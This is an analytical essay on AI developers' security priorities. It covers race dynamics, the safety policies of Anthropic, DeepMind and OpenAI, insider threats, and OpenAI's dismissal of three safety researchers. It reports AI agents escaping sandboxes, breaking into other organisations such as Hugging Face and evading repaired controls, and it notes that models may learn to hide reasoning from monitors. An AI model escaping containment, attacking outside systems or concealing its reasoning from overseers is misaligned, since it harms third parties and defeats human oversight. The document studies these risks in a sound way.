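Internal safeguards take time, but going without them can also cause delays. OpenAI spent weeks of the summer investigating its escaped agents, repairing systems and holding back training.

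A delay matters more when the next competitor is close behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap varying between four and 14 months. If all American developers stopped work for two weeks, they would use up about 7 percent of a seven-month lead, or about 12 percent of a four-month lead. A safeguard that slowed research by a tenth for a year would delay it by about five weeks.

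These figures compare released models. Developers on both sides may have better ones that they use only internally, and the gap may have changed since January. Even so, the figures suggest that the United States could accept a delay of several weeks to work on its worst internal weaknesses without losing its lead, but not a long series of such delays. A delay of years would lose the lead unless China slowed down too.

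The gap between the leading American companies is much smaller. OpenAI and Anthropic tend to release competing models within weeks of each other, so either could lose first place by pausing for two weeks. This gives their executives a commercial reason to avoid delay, separate from the danger of falling behind China.

### When theft gives the lead away

A faster developer gives a thief more to steal. In the earlier calculation, a rival who stole a year's worth of training methods cut a twelve-month lead to about seven months, a loss of about 22 weeks. Pausing for two weeks to improve security would therefore help the developer stay ahead if it reduced the chance of such a theft by more than about nine percentage points (2 ÷ 22). If the thief might also take the newest model's weights, a smaller reduction would justify the pause.

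People who fear China most should therefore be among the strongest supporters of slowing down to keep spies out. They should also want strict controls on staff, since a foreign intelligence service may recruit an employee. Katzke and Futerman note that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, leaked key information to the Soviet Union despite heavy secrecy.

By the same reasoning, a developer has much less cause to worry about its agents or its leaders. An agent that breaks into another company's server usually gives nothing to China, and neither does a chief executive who uses an unreleased model against his critics. A developer that cared only about its lead would watch its employees for theft and neglect these other internal threats unless an incident delayed its research.

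### Speed and security at OpenAI

OpenAI's employees began raising concerns about security before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, according to the Reuters report in NDTV. Some who took their concerns to top leaders and the board came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, later wrote that competition was so tense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even against the country's greatest adversaries.

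Three people familiar with the company's practices said it had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including sandboxes, the enclosed environments where researchers test new models. Employees often changed the tools for their own work, and the changes were not always checked. The three were worried about attacks from outside, but a weak sandbox can also let agents out.

OpenAI replied that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in defending against insiders, criminals and states. It said it now reviews its internal tools regularly. In August, according to one unnamed source, the executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure. The company announced plans for another "internal security sprint" after Reuters asked it for comment.

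Most of the critics are anonymous, and DePue was describing the industry's leaders in general. But if the figure for the engineers is right, OpenAI had the people to do this work before August and had them working on something else. That fits the employees' account of the company's priorities better than a shortage of staff would.

### A mathematical model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model in which competition leads teams to drop precautions even though every team wants to avoid a disaster. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a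 disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States regards China in this second way.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ. Taking a win from a rival is worth *s* × *e*, since the AI works with probability *s* and the team then gains *e*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

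*s* × *e* / μ = 1/*n*, or *s* = μ / (*e* × *n*).

If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can benefit by changing only its own choice.

With two teams, a maximum capability of 1 and an enmity of 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, both teams choose complete safety and the chance of disaster is zero. The paper's formulas for better-informed teams give less reassuring results.

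| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 42% |

Information about teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak has to take risks to win, and a team that knows a rival is close behind drops precautions to stay ahead. AI companies publish test scores and release products, so they are probably closer to knowing each other's capabilities than to knowing nothing about them.

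When every team knows every capability, the winner's safety level is its margin over the runner-up divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a healthy lead leaves room for safety. However, the margin is the difference in capability before any team gives up precautions, so better researchers or more chips increase it, but skipping safeguards does not. A developer that gets ahead by skipping them has already given up the safety that its lead was supposed to allow.

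The example depends most on setting the maximum capability at 1, which lets a team make up for the largest possible difference in capability by abandoning all its precautions. If the maximum were 2, two uninformed teams would choose complete safety even with an enmity of 1. The number of teams also matters, since the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent with five uninformed teams when the maximum capability and enmity are both 1.

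Armstrong and colleagues also assume a single winner, one choice of safety level for the whole race, and no laws or agreements. In their model, every precaution slows development, although in practice some barely do and others prevent long interruptions. The model's percentages are therefore not forecasts, and it is more useful for showing that fear of a rival can increase the danger by itself. A leader who persuades his staff that a competitor's success would be a catastrophe increases their enmity toward that competitor, and therefore the risk they will accept from their own AI.

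### Why a race to superintelligence may defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman go further and argue that anyone who accepts the strongest reasons for racing should want to avoid a race. They assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states know this and act to survive. They describe three dangers the United States would have to overcome to win.

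The first is war. If China believed that an American project would make its nuclear weapons useless, it might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. It could also try to keep up by stealing the research. Keeping spies out would make it harder for China to keep pace, but would also give it more reason to use force. China might wait if it thought it could win, but then the race would be very close and the United States would have no spare months for safety. The comfortable lead that Aschenbrenner wants for the sake of safety is also the situation most likely to provoke an attack.

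If the project survived, its owners would have to control the AI they had built. A decisive advantage requires AI to improve extremely fast, which leaves little time to develop methods of control or check whether they still work. A race shortens that time and draws researchers away from work on control.

Even a system under full control could destroy what the United States was trying to defend. The few people in charge of it, whether in a company or the government, would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over China. They would also have built it quickly and in secret, giving the public and Congress little chance to object.

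Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a "trust dilemma". In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each would rather hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears that the other will. They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table, read in the usual order, swaps the 2 and the 0, but their text makes the intended values clear.)

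Let *p* be the probability that the other country holds back. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better when *p* is more than about 11 percent, so very little trust would be enough. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, each country would need to be more than 50 percent sure that the other would hold back. If a country thought that winning alone would be better than mutual restraint, it would race even against a rival it trusted. Restraint therefore depends largely on convincing leaders that winning would itself be dangerous.

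Rendall and colleagues, who also oppose racing, doubt that one nuclear power would attack another over what looks like harmless computing, and think that many leaders would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But leaders who dismissed it would have little reason to race for it. The risk of war would rise if leaders could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. A race could also worsen tensions over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

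A treaty would also be harder to check than Katzke and Futerman suggest. They argued in 2024 that other countries could tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI, partly by its enormous data centres. By 2026 companies were using the same models to serve customers and to help develop their successors, so a large data centre is weaker evidence of its owner's intentions. Rendall and his co-authors expect that better methods will eventually let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would make monitoring even harder.

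Racing for a decisive lead risks war, loss of control and tyranny at home. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States can pursue an ordinary technological lead without racing to superintelligence, so a developer who wants only an ordinary lead can reply that these risks don't apply. But protecting an ordinary lead does not justify accepting serious internal dangers, and a delay of a few weeks would be acceptable.

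### Anthropic's terms on competitors

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause regardless of what its competitors did. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards held the risk to an acceptable level.

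Anthropic dropped this unconditional promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February. The company's reason was that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, sets out what the company will do in three situations. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a similar cost, or that help double the pace of AI progress.

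| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has such a model or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it stops believing that it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that case | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
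| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt for the same cost or less | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The policy contains no promise to delay in a close race against a careless competitor, when the pressure to drop safeguards would be greatest. In an April revision, Anthropic made explicit that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. It is therefore free to pause, but outsiders could not accuse it of breaking a promise if it carried on. The company also admits that it often won't know which situation it is in, because it cannot see its competitors' unreleased models.

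Some of this is reasonable, since a lone pause might achieve little if a less careful company took the lead, and a promise that a company will abandon under pressure is of limited use. But Anthropic applies the same condition to measures that would delay it much less. The policy recommends that, once AI can automate research, the whole industry should restrict the ability of insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", to get round rules on the use of models. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following this recommendation unilaterally. A competitor's carelessness might justify finishing a model sooner, but it has little bearing on whether Anthropic's board can inspect what its chief executive does with that model.

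Anthropic's plans for itself are more demanding than that condition suggests. It intends to keep logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for concerning behaviour by people and models. Whether this restrains its leaders will depend on who receives the results.

### Pauses after the summer, and the case for slowing down together

After their agents broke into other organisations' systems, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some work without waiting for competitors to do so. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement-learning training for two weeks on models meant for release. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

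In late September, after another agent got past its controls, OpenAI stopped further training of its most capable models and their use of software tools. The Wall Street Journal reported that it then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Both companies had released new flagship models earlier that month, so neither had lost its lead because of the August pauses. However, they stopped only after their models had harmed other organisations, when carrying on would have been hard to defend in public.

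In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) then argued that developers must slow the improvement of their models before the next accident, so that work on the risks can catch up. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He warned that within six to 12 months, more powerful agents that behaved like this could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

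His plan begins with outside evaluators who work inside each company, with access similar to an employee's, and can check how it trains and protects its models. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an arrangement with other countries, including China. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would too.

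Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting Amodei lead the effort. Anthropic was ahead and preparing to go public, so limits on everyone's speed could protect its position. This is a good reason for someone other than the leading company to set the limits, but it doesn't justify continuing to race. Karpf himself thinks an unrestrained race for customers and investors would probably produce the worst outcomes.

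The objection that China would not slow down is more serious. Amodei says even an extra year or two before models become critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk. But a seven-month lead can provide at most seven extra months if China continues at full speed and the United States wants to avoid falling behind. If American developers worked at half their usual pace, for example, China would catch up after 14 months, and the Americans would have made seven months' progress in that time. To gain a year or more, the United States would have to widen its lead first or persuade China to slow down as well.

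Amodei wants both to slow AI development and to keep China behind, and the two aims conflict. He supports limits on the sale of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stronger protection against theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation. China has little reason to join a slowdown whose sponsors also promise to keep it behind. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the plan as an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". Trump also rejected a slowdown, although the US and Chinese governments have since agreed to hold talks on AI.

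China's refusal would not prevent American companies from admitting evaluators or agreeing on how to isolate their tests. Much of the pressure on these companies comes from one another, and an agreement among them would relieve it while giving up little of the lead over China. Competition law may be the more immediate obstacle, because rivals who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult and need the government's support.

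## The argument that internal threats come first, and how to divide effort

The argument for dealing with internal threats before external ones has four premises. The first is that a developer can decide what its own staff and models are allowed to do, but not how fast its rivals work. The others are that insiders are already past the outer defences, that controls on insiders also limit intruders, and that a company which cannot manage its own people and models loses the trust it needs for everything else. All four are at least partly true, but together they do not justify a general rule that internal threats come first.

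### How well the premises hold up

OpenAI can remove an engineer's access within a day, but it cannot make Moonshot AI stop distilling models or stop a foreign intelligence service from taking an interest in it. Improving its own permissions, logs and test environments therefore has a fairly predictable effect, while trying to get ahead of a rival may achieve nothing if the rival speeds up too.

That is a good reason to put internal work ahead of racing, but it gives little reason to put it ahead of keeping out hackers. A developer can't control hackers, but it controls the systems they attack and can strengthen their defenses. Its control over insiders is also limited. After OpenAI repaired its controls, its agents got past them again, and nobody on the staff controls the chief executive.

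To illustrate the premise about access, suppose a thief who wants a training method has to get into the network, take over an account that can open the right files, and copy them out unnoticed, with a 30 percent chance of success at each stage. An outsider then succeeds in 2.7 percent of attempts (0.3³). An employee who already has such an account only has to copy the files out unnoticed, so he succeeds in 30 percent of attempts, about eleven times as often.

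The number of attempts matters as much as the success rate. If employees try three times in a year and succeed 30% of the time, while outsiders try 200 times and succeed 2.7% of the time, the company should expect 0.9 successful thefts by employees and 5.4 by outsiders. These numbers are invented, but outsiders surely try far more often than employees.

The premise is strongest for AI agents, which can have an employee's access but make far more attempts. Anthropic recorded six break-ins in 141,006 test runs. That rate would hardly matter in a workforce of a few thousand people, but it matters a good deal when a company runs its models hundreds of thousands of times.

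Controls on insiders often limit intruders too. Anthropic (2026) still publishes its October 2024 security plans, which proposed dividing its data and systems into compartments both to contain attacks and to reduce insider risk. It also planned to require more than one person to approve access to weights, plant fake weights as bait for thieves, and sweep its offices for listening devices. According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), security that keeps a thief from taking a model's weights also makes it harder for the model to copy itself out.

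However, defences against hackers also stop some dishonest engineers, so the overlap is a reason to adopt shared controls early, but not to put insiders first. Some internal controls could even help an intruder. A spy who got into the central archive of development logs that Anthropic plans to keep could follow the company's research without breaking into individual projects.

The premise about trust is harder to test. A developer needs customers to hand over data, employees to report mistakes and governments to share what they know about spies. All of them may be less willing to do so after the company's own agents have attacked someone. But a breach by outsiders also reduces trust, since a hospital whose records appear online will care little whether an employee or a hacker put them there. A company worried about its reputation may also hide its internal failures.

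The argument justifies starting early on containing AI agents, which act very often and from the inside, and on limiting access, which protects against almost every attacker. It does not show that a dishonest employee is more dangerous than a foreign hacker, or that a developer should postpone work on its outer defences.

### The insiders Anthropic left out

Developers have had to decide in writing which attackers they will try to stop. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the ASL-3 security standard applied to models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons such as biological ones, or that could do the work of a junior researcher at the company. The standard was meant to protect the weights against most thieves, including criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, Anthropic's own employees and state programmes that attack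 many targets indiscriminately. It did not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, or about ten other groups with comparable resources.

A footnote then excluded many employees from the threats the standard covered. Before May 2025 Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". From 14 May it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. It defined sophisticated insiders by their access rather than their skill, as anyone who had standing access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. The standard therefore covered theft by a salesman without such access, but not by an engineer who worked with the weights every day.

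Anthropic gave a separate reason for each of the dangers that triggered the standard. For weapons, it worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets round a model's safeguards on a wide range of requests, than from theft, and that the relatively few employees who could steal a model would not add much to the risk. For AI that automates research, it was mainly worried that a model would sabotage the company from inside, which does not require anyone to steal weights.

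Anthropic is right to judge a control by how much harm it would prevent. A company spends its money badly if it pays to stop a rare theft while a jailbreak gives everyone the same abilities. But Anthropic compared how likely the two events were, not how easily it could undo them. A developer can usually repair its safeguards once it learns of a jailbreak, whereas an employee who posts the weights online permanently releases a copy without safeguards. A single theft could therefore let many people use the model without safeguards, which is the outcome Anthropic feared.

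Critics also objected to the definition. An exclusion for everyone who can request access may cover many people, and Anthropic did not say how many. It also did not make clear whether insiders included the staff of cloud companies that run its models. If so, the exclusion was much wider than most readers would have supposed. Otherwise, Anthropic had promised to keep out corporate espionage teams whose colleagues might have physical access to the machines. Anthropic called the change minor, but made it eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard.

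Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mentions the exclusion only in its record of past changes. The company now promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections but no longer lists the attackers they should stop, so it is unclear whether they now cover the excluded insiders. For models that could replace scarce experts in designing new chemical or biological weapons, the policy recommends that the whole industry aim for roughly RAND's SL4. The limits it recommends on all insiders, including the chief executive, apply only once AI can automate research or dramatically speed it up.

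Anthropic's 2025 standard gave priority to neither outsiders nor insiders. The company promised to stop the attackers in both groups that a good security team could reasonably expect to stop, and left out the hardest ones.

### What Google DeepMind and OpenAI require

Google DeepMind matches levels of security to what a model can do. It recommends "Security Level 2+" for models that could give serious help with weapons, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation. This level starts from RAND's SL2, which leaves out insiders, and adds measures such as a dedicated insider risk team, background checks on people with sensitive access and reviews of training data for signs of tampering. Google DeepMind recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI development. It recommends level 4 for a model that could replace any of the company's AI research teams at about the same cost,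 but stresses that the whole industry would have to adopt that level.

DeepMind openly weighs these levels against their downsides. It accepts that well-resourced states might want a model skilled at hacking. But it expects defenders to use AI as well, and concludes that stronger protection for such a model is probably not worth the harm to innovation.

DeepMind requires less protection against employees misusing a model than against employees stealing one. It says its existing background checks and access restrictions deal effectively with misuse by staff, so it requires nothing more for now. That conclusion is confident, given how little evidence such misuse leaves. However, once a model can substantially accelerate AI research, or might be able to evade basic oversight, DeepMind requires a risk assessment that covers high-risk internal uses. Its scrutiny of internal use therefore focuses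 much more on what the model might do than on how employees might misuse it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also starts from a model's capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the High level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, argues that OpenAI's security principles are too general to show how strong the resulting security would be, and that too little in the framework would hold the company to account.

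The people who approve the safeguards are among those the safeguards might need to restrain. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, and the company's leaders decide. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision on most risk reports. The board and a separate trust must also approve a report if the company's argument for going ahead relies heavily on risks that other developers' models already pose.

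OpenAI's practice has changed faster than its Preparedness Framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company was rewriting it in August, after the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that its Astra model might be Critical for cybersecurity. On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, including tamper-proof records of what agents do. The guidelines did not cover how staff or customers use models, and the company was still working on a framework to codify them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for all stages: isolation during research, close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release.

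### Where the engineers went

Staffing is better evidence of a company's priorities than a written policy, because engineers who work on security cannot work on the next model. If OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August, as one unnamed source told Reuters, that was a very large change for a company racing its competitors.

OpenAI's statements support the direction of that report, though not the number. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) says the company described substantial engineering work, significant costs and delays to research. OpenAI isolated untrusted code more strictly, cut back standing permissions and removed shared services that agents might exploit. Automated monitors now watch its most capable models when they use tools. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot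 establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

Projects that fell short of OpenAI's new requirements could not proceed until the upgrades were finished, said Amelia Glaese, a vice president at the company, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment research to the secured systems first. Its September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models lasted 11 days. The company has since built a control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

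Most of this work dealt with OpenAI's own models rather than spies or dishonest staff, though some of it helps against all three. For example, the company strengthened the encryption of model weights during Astra's development, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A hacker could also have exploited the same standing permissions as an agent. But OpenAI made these changes in response to the break-in, so they don't show how it had ranked the threats beforehand.

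In its 2025 policy, Anthropic expected the ASL-3 standard to require 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks, which would be 100 to 200 people in a company of 2,000. By April 2026 it had launched "moonshot" research projects to protect against the world's best-resourced attackers. It has also tightened its controls on agents since the summer, so it appears to treat agents as the urgent problem and the most capable states as a longer-term one.

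### Why effort should follow the loss a control prevents

A company choosing between these uses of its engineers needs to know how much harm each would prevent, which depends on more than the size of the threat. If nothing the company can afford would stop a theft by a leading intelligence service, money spent trying is wasted, however much damage the theft would do.

Suppose a developer faces the three threats below and can buy one control against each, all at the same price. The figures are invented, and losses are in millions of dollars.

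| Threat | Chance in a year | Loss if it happens | Expected loss | Share the control prevents | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employee misuses an internal model | 10% | 100 | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| A state steals the weights | 4% | 500 | 20 | 10% | 2 |
| An agent breaks into another organisation | 20% | 30 | 6 | 50% | 3 |

Theft by a state is the largest threat, but the control against it is the worst use of money because it prevents only a tenth of the expected loss. The control against misuse by employees prevents more than twice as much loss, although that threat is half as large.

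Now suppose the same money would buy stricter limits on who can open which systems. These limits prevent 40 percent of the expected loss from misuse by employees and 10 percent of the expected loss from theft, so they save 4 + 2, or 6. That total makes them a better purchase than any of the three, even though they reduce losses from misuse less than the control designed for it and losses from theft no more than the control designed for that.

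The order depends heavily on how well the control against theft works, even if the threat from states stays the same. If that control were 15 percent effective instead of 10, it would overtake the control on agents, and at 25 percent it would overtake the control on employees. At 30 percent it would save 6, the same as the access limits.

Buying one control also changes the value of the others. After the developer introduces the access limits, its expected losses are 6 from misuse by employees, 18 from theft and 6 from agents. If each specialised control still prevents the same share of the remaining losses, the controls on employees and agents would now save 3 each, and the control against theft would save 1.8. The controls on employees and agents are now equally good, although the one on employees had looked clearly better before. A developer should therefore recalculate after each purchase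 rather than rank the threats once and work down the list.

In practice, controls differ in cost, so a developer also has to divide each control's saving by its cost, including the time researchers lose. If the access limits cost twice as much as each of the other controls, they would save only 3 for the price of one other control, and the control on employees would be the better first purchase.

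### What the calculation misses

Nobody knows whether a state has a 4 percent or a 16 percent chance of stealing a particular company's weights this year. At 16 percent, the expected loss from theft rises to 80. Even the weak control against theft then saves 8, more than the controls on employees or agents, and the access limits save 12. The access limits remain the best of the four purchases as long as the chance of theft is above 2 percent, so a control that works against several threats also gives some protection against a bad estimate.

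A developer can learn more about its controls than about its enemies. It cannot observe how often a foreign intelligence service will try to steal its weights, but it can pay specialists to try and ask trusted employees to attempt to misuse a model. Such tests might show whether a control is 10 or 30 percent effective, a difference large enough to reverse the order in the example. They are less informative about the most capable states, because no hired team can fully reproduce those states' methods. DeepMind acknowledges that its risk assessments will often be partly subjective.

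Averages also don't show which losses a company can repair. A 4 percent annual chance of theft means about a one in three chance of at least one theft in ten years (1 − 0.96¹⁰), and the developer cannot recover stolen weights. An agent's breach is more likely in any one year, but the developer can usually fix the fault and compensate the victim.

The calculation barely works for a disaster as large as an AI-enabled coup, because the whole ranking then depends on a guess about probability that nobody can check. A 0.1 percent chance of a loss of 100,000 is an expected loss of 100, nearly three times the total for the three threats in the table. If the chance is 0.01 percent, the expected loss falls to 10. A more sensible approach is to require a minimum of protection against irreversible losses first, as developers try to do when they tie security levels to dangerous capabilities, and then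 divide the rest of the budget by expected loss.

Attackers also respond to defences. A state that can no longer hack its way in may bribe an engineer. If half the thefts blocked by a control happened by another route instead, a control that seemed 30 percent effective would really be 15 percent effective, and would save 3 instead of 6. Anthropic cites "continually adaptive attackers" as a reason it cannot guarantee that its protections will always be strong enough.

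Models can also adapt through training. If a developer rewards a model for reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to hide the reasoning that would have alerted a monitor. OpenAI's September guidelines therefore recommend keeping a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that score it in training, The Indian Express reports. Estimates are more likely to hold for honest mistakes by staff, who are not trying to defeat the controls.

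The table also includes everyone's losses, while a company may consider only its own. If an agent's breach causes losses of 30 and the developer bears only 5 of them, the control on agents would save it just 0.5, and it would buy that control last. If the developer expected to have to compensate the victims in full, the control would again be worth 3 to it.

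## Legitimacy and the power to police insiders

The monitoring that catches thieves can also expose employees who report that their company is endangering outsiders. How far a developer may go in policing its staff depends partly on whether its power is legitimate.

### Power over people who never agreed to it

The British political theorist David Beetham set out three conditions for legitimate power in *The Legitimation of Power* (1991). Whoever holds the power must gain and use it under established rules. The powerful and the people under them must share beliefs that justify those rules. And the people under the power must express their consent through actions such as voting, swearing an oath or signing a contract. Power can meet each condition more or less fully. A company's power over its employees meets all three conditions fairly well, but its power over outsiders does not.

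The rules mostly favour the developer. Company law lets directors decide what to build, and employers in California can usually dismiss staff without giving a reason. Whether OpenAI has kept to the rules is now before a court. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and tested models without proper oversight despite knowing they were dangerous. OpenAI replied that the state appeared to be singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab had found, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Even if that is true, other developers may simply have the same legal problem.

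Shared beliefs support some of a developer's power. Most people accept that a company may keep trade secrets and choose its own staff, but far fewer would accept that it may put strangers' computers at risk because it fears falling behind a competitor. A developer can appeal to the broader belief that safe and capable AI would benefit everyone, but it then has to show outsiders that its conduct serves that purpose.

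Consent is the hardest condition to meet. Employees sign contracts and customers accept terms of use, but Hugging Face never agreed to be the target of a test. Almost two-thirds of Americans think AI is developing too quickly, according to a poll reported in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. That makes it hard to claim that the public tacitly agrees, though a poll is not an act of consent or refusal in Beetham's sense. Outsiders can consent mainly through laws that their representatives pass. Where those laws are missing or weak, the nearest substitute is being able to find out what a developer is doing and challenge it, which depends heavily on what its employees are free to report.

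### Why OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three had worked on keeping models "monitorable", meaning that people can read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's account, describes what they were doing before the dismissals.

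Over the summer, staff at several AI companies discussed new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid them. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also sent it to Greenblatt after removing company secrets and getting OpenAI's permission to speak to him.

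Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. He had argued internally that METR would not get enough access, while Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyse the records, and Korbak talked to him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

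On 1 September, *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker, called in the three researchers and others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate 2 p.m. meetings and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date.

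The researchers say they received no written reasons. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and added that "talking to METR was my job", according to The Indian Express (2026). Balesni says the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says she was accused of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI almost a year earlier to remove that access, opened one sensitive message by mistake in September, and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself, which makes the reason Wang says she was given harder to understand.

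On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. They denied being the source of the leak, said they had acted within the company's working norms, and urged OpenAI not to use their dismissal as a "pretext" for ending its work with outside auditors, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. OpenAI replied the next day that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, that its inquiry had found a breach of trust beyond what their letter described, and that their safety concerns had nothing to do with the decision. It also referred to a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. The spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

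OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, who received it or which policies they broke. Neither side has published the Signal messages, and some presumably no longer exist. All three researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies being the source of the leak.

The public evidence does not show that OpenAI retaliated against these three. Both an honest leak inquiry and a retaliatory one would probably have started with them, because the leak concerned the kind of design they had campaigned against. Pachocki had raised similar concerns in public and still works at OpenAI. But OpenAI has asked people to trust its conclusion without showing any evidence for it. Balesni himself said he partly hoped the explanation was a badly run investigation, paranoia and lack of sleep.

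Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but the effect he describes does not depend on OpenAI's motives, because employees who do not know what the three did wrong cannot be sure how to avoid doing the same.

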